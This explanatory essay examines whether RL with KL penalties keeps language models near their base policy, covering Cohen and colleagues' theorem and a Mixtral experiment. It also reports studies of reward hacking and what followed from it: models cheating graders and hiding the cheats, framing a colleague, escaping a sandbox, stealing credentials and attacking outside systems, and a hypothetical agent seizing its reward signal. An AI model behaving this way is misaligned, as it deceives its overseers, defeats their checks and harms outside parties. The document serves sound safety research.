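
RL with the KL penalty therefore reweights the answers the base policy might already give. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

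Suppose the base policy gives an honest answer worth 0.5 points 99.9% of the time, and otherwise uses a trick that fools the grader and earns 1 point. If β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the trick by e⁵, or about 148, and the trained model uses it 13% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 22,000, and the model then uses the trick 96% of the time.

### How RL exploits an imitator's uncertainty

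In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues accept that the penalty would give strong protection if the base policy were a trusted person's real policy. If the courier would never block a fire exit, a robot whose policy has a finite divergence from hers would never block one either. But engineers have only an imitator of her, and cloning keeps the divergence small with the demonstrator's policy as the first argument, whereas this protection needs her policy as the second.

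Suppose the imitator has a 1% chance of blocking the exit and the courier never blocks it. The courier's divergence from the imitator is then only about 0.01 nats. A robot that acts exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the courier.

Better training can't remove all such errors, because a careful imitator has to be unsure about situations in which it has never seen the demonstrator. In a new building, for example, it might give a probability of 0.999 to the courier crossing the carpet on one trip in ten, as she really would, and 0.001 to her crossing it on every trip. An RL agent that gets more reward for crossing then crosses every time. The table shows the agent's total divergence, in nats, from the imitator and from the courier's real policy.

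| Trips, all across the carpet | From the imitator | From the courier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 230 |

The imitator predicts each trip from the trips before it, as if the courier had made them. After a few crossings, it assigns a probability near 1 to her always crossing, so each further crossing adds almost nothing to the total. That total can't exceed ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats, however long the pattern runs. With β = 1, the total penalty is at most 6.9 points, while a gain of half a point per trip adds up to 50 points over 100 trips and 500 over 1,000.

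### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an ideal imitator ξ that uses the universal prior, in which each extra bit of a program's length halves its weight. Let U be what the agent maximises, such as its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let E be an event that happens for the first time after the history h. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something or, for an event, recognises it. For any value v below the best the agent could achieve, there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies

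KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ ln 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h))

Here d is a small constant and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The last term in Δ is the length of a number that tells the program when it has found a good enough policy. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof does.)

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator, and add instructions to search for a policy that scores more than v once E has happened, and then to follow that policy.
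2. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier recording can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true of every program, so when E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight predicts the high-scoring policy. Following this policy costs at most Δ ln 2 nats for the rest of the agent's life.

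If the extra instructions took 200 bits, for example, the total would be about 139 nats, or 0.00014 nats per token over a million tokens.

More demonstrations help very little, because the bound doesn't depend on how many there are. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, so K(E) rises for the simplest one remaining, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Even the clock reaching a round number for the first time counts as an event. An agent can imitate the demonstrator until such an event and save its allowed divergence for afterwards.

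This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's case for pure imitation. An imitator that samples its actions from ξ might follow one of these altered programs with a probability of only 2⁻²⁰⁰, but if the reward is high enough, an RL agent can deliberately choose the actions that program would take.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Real neural networks don't use the universal prior and might give a complicated plan far less weight than the ideal imitator does. The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the bound, but not that training will find it or that a high score is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for the harm separately, by describing an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering.

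Replacing the KL penalty with a limit on another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would allow an agent to carry out a forbidden plan 1% of the time, even if the base policy perfectly copied someone who would never do so. The KL penalty at least rules out anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

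In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that an agent able to judge what would earn reward in a new situation could probably also judge what behaviour would be normal there. Another replied that reward can extend beyond human behaviour, since we might reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would have taken the steps it used. The objection is reasonable for situations that differ only slightly from the recordings, but developers most want RL for work like the malaria example.

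### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An RL agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. Another program scored how positive the tone of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The reward is plausible because good teachers may tend to have cheerful students, but few people would want a teacher to maximise it.

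The researchers had trouble finding a workable penalty per token. A weak one made no difference once the agent had found a strategy with a high reward, and a strong one kept the agent from learning. So they capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral in each conversation. They ran four experiments with a cap of 10 nats and three with a cap of 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

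The agents learned to say nothing, fairly often with 10 nats and more reliably with 20. The student then often said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silence takes up few tokens, so the agent could fit in many more replies. For example, twenty empty replies score 10 points, while five delighted ones score at most 5.

The agents used much of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more replies, which likewise used budget almost only at the start.

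GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 88.7%. It judged the original more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents in 96% of comparisons.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent switch permanently to a pattern that the base policy follows in only one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to predict.

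They then doubled the conversation's length without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Silence stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour.

The experiment tests only part of the theory, and its silent teacher is rude rather than dangerous. It shows that RL can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, but not that a model would give as much probability to a complicated plan just because the plan maximises reward.

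### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator that asks for help as the base policy, because it assigns each action the lowest probability under any plausible model of the demonstrator. In the carpet example, one model assigns crossing a probability of 0.1 and the other assigns it 1, so the cautious imitator uses 0.1 on every trip. A hundred crossings then take 230 nats instead of 6.9.

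If the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible models, the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to an action can't be higher than the probability she would give it. The agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from her, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The cautious imitator assigns zero probability to any action she would never take, so the agent can't take such an action without making the divergence infinite.

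Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new rule is safer, but it sometimes leaves the agent with no acceptable action, and the agent must then stop or ask the demonstrator. Designers can withhold reward for unfinished tasks so that the agent acts whenever the rule allows it to. The rule also limits how far the agent can exceed people, since some useful plans are unlike anything a person might do.

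Nobody has built such a base policy for a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

### Evidence that RL stays close to its starting point

RL often changes a model less than further imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. At similar skill on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost much more.

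The divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task predicted well how much the model forgot. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and for the language models it explained 71%. RL produced smaller divergences because it learns from answers that the model already tends to write. When Shenfeld and colleagues made training labels for the image task that were correct and as close as possible to the original model's predictions, supervised learning on them caused even less forgetting than RL.

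*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than RL, and attributes the difference to the order of the policies in the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning puts the target policy first, while RL puts the learner's policy first. In a simple mathematical model with several separate kinds of behaviour, RL could change one and leave the others mostly alone. When the initial policy had only one kind, supervised fine-tuning could forget less than RL.

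Staying close to the starting model may preserve safety as well as skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with many settings. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models' divergence per token from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less.

These results are a good reason to prefer small changes, but they don't answer Cohen and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues tested earlier skills with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, programming and following instructions, not with tasks where cheating would increase the reward. If RL tends to find the nearest policy with a high reward, it will find an honest solution when that is nearest, but a trick that fools the grader may be nearer when the model can already use the trick and can't yet do the task.

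### Reward hacking and its spread

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether it leads to other bad behaviour. They trained four open models on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to cheat with most of the penalty strengths tried (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02).

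The cheating spread unevenly to other kinds of misbehaviour. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned about the cheats from invented documents and trained without a penalty, and two of the four learned to cheat. Those two models' four training runs scored between 5.7% and 12.8% on a combined measure of misbehaviour in unrelated tests. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The increase was less clear for one of the two models, because RL on the same problems without the opportunity to cheat had also made it misbehave slightly more.

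Imitation contributed too, since training on the invented documents raised the misbehaviour score of two of the four models before any RL, though one of these two never learned to cheat in the second version. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model gave no misaligned answers on the paper's main test, but an internal pattern associated with a "toxic" character became more active.

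The strongest penalty that Golechha and colleagues tried may also have made cheating harder to notice. With β = 0.02, one model more often wrote out a sincere attempt at the problem and then cheated without mentioning it. This fits how the penalty is calculated, since pages of normal reasoning add almost nothing to it and a brief cheat at the end may add only a few nats. Golechha and colleagues say this unspoken cheating may be why they saw less misbehaviour elsewhere.

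Larger experiments have found more severe effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's RL environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

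The model still appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour wouldn't earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was protecting itself, sabotaging research or seeking reward beyond the current task. Much of its earlier character may therefore have survived, but only where it didn't conflict with getting a high score, so ordinary tests of behaviour can easily miss the problem. The model resembles the policy in Cohen and colleagues' proof, which imitates until a certain event and then pursues reward.

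### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that optimises for its grader's approval acts like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, because a capable model might recognise a test if the instructions stated the grader's preference. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

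They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in an RL run that trained for capability, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on programming-style choices, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed much less during RL, so RL had not simply made them more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

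In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat. Changing the documents moved behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average in the original model and by 86 in the cheating version.

These results are the most direct evidence that RL can weaken the argument from imitation. Later in training, o3's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. A faithful copy of an honest person would not behave this way. But the versions tested lacked safety training, so the results don't show how often the finished model would break a promise.

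Real incidents are harder to trace to one stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report cannot separate the effects of imitation from those of RL.

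Developers can also change the RL itself. In an assessment of its models' security incidents, Anthropic suggests that new RL and alignment training environments explain a later improvement, and offers some evidence. It admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) builds on the observation that much of the gain from RL comes from changing a model's weights in one main direction. Keeping that direction close to one learned from trusted training substantially delayed reward hacking.
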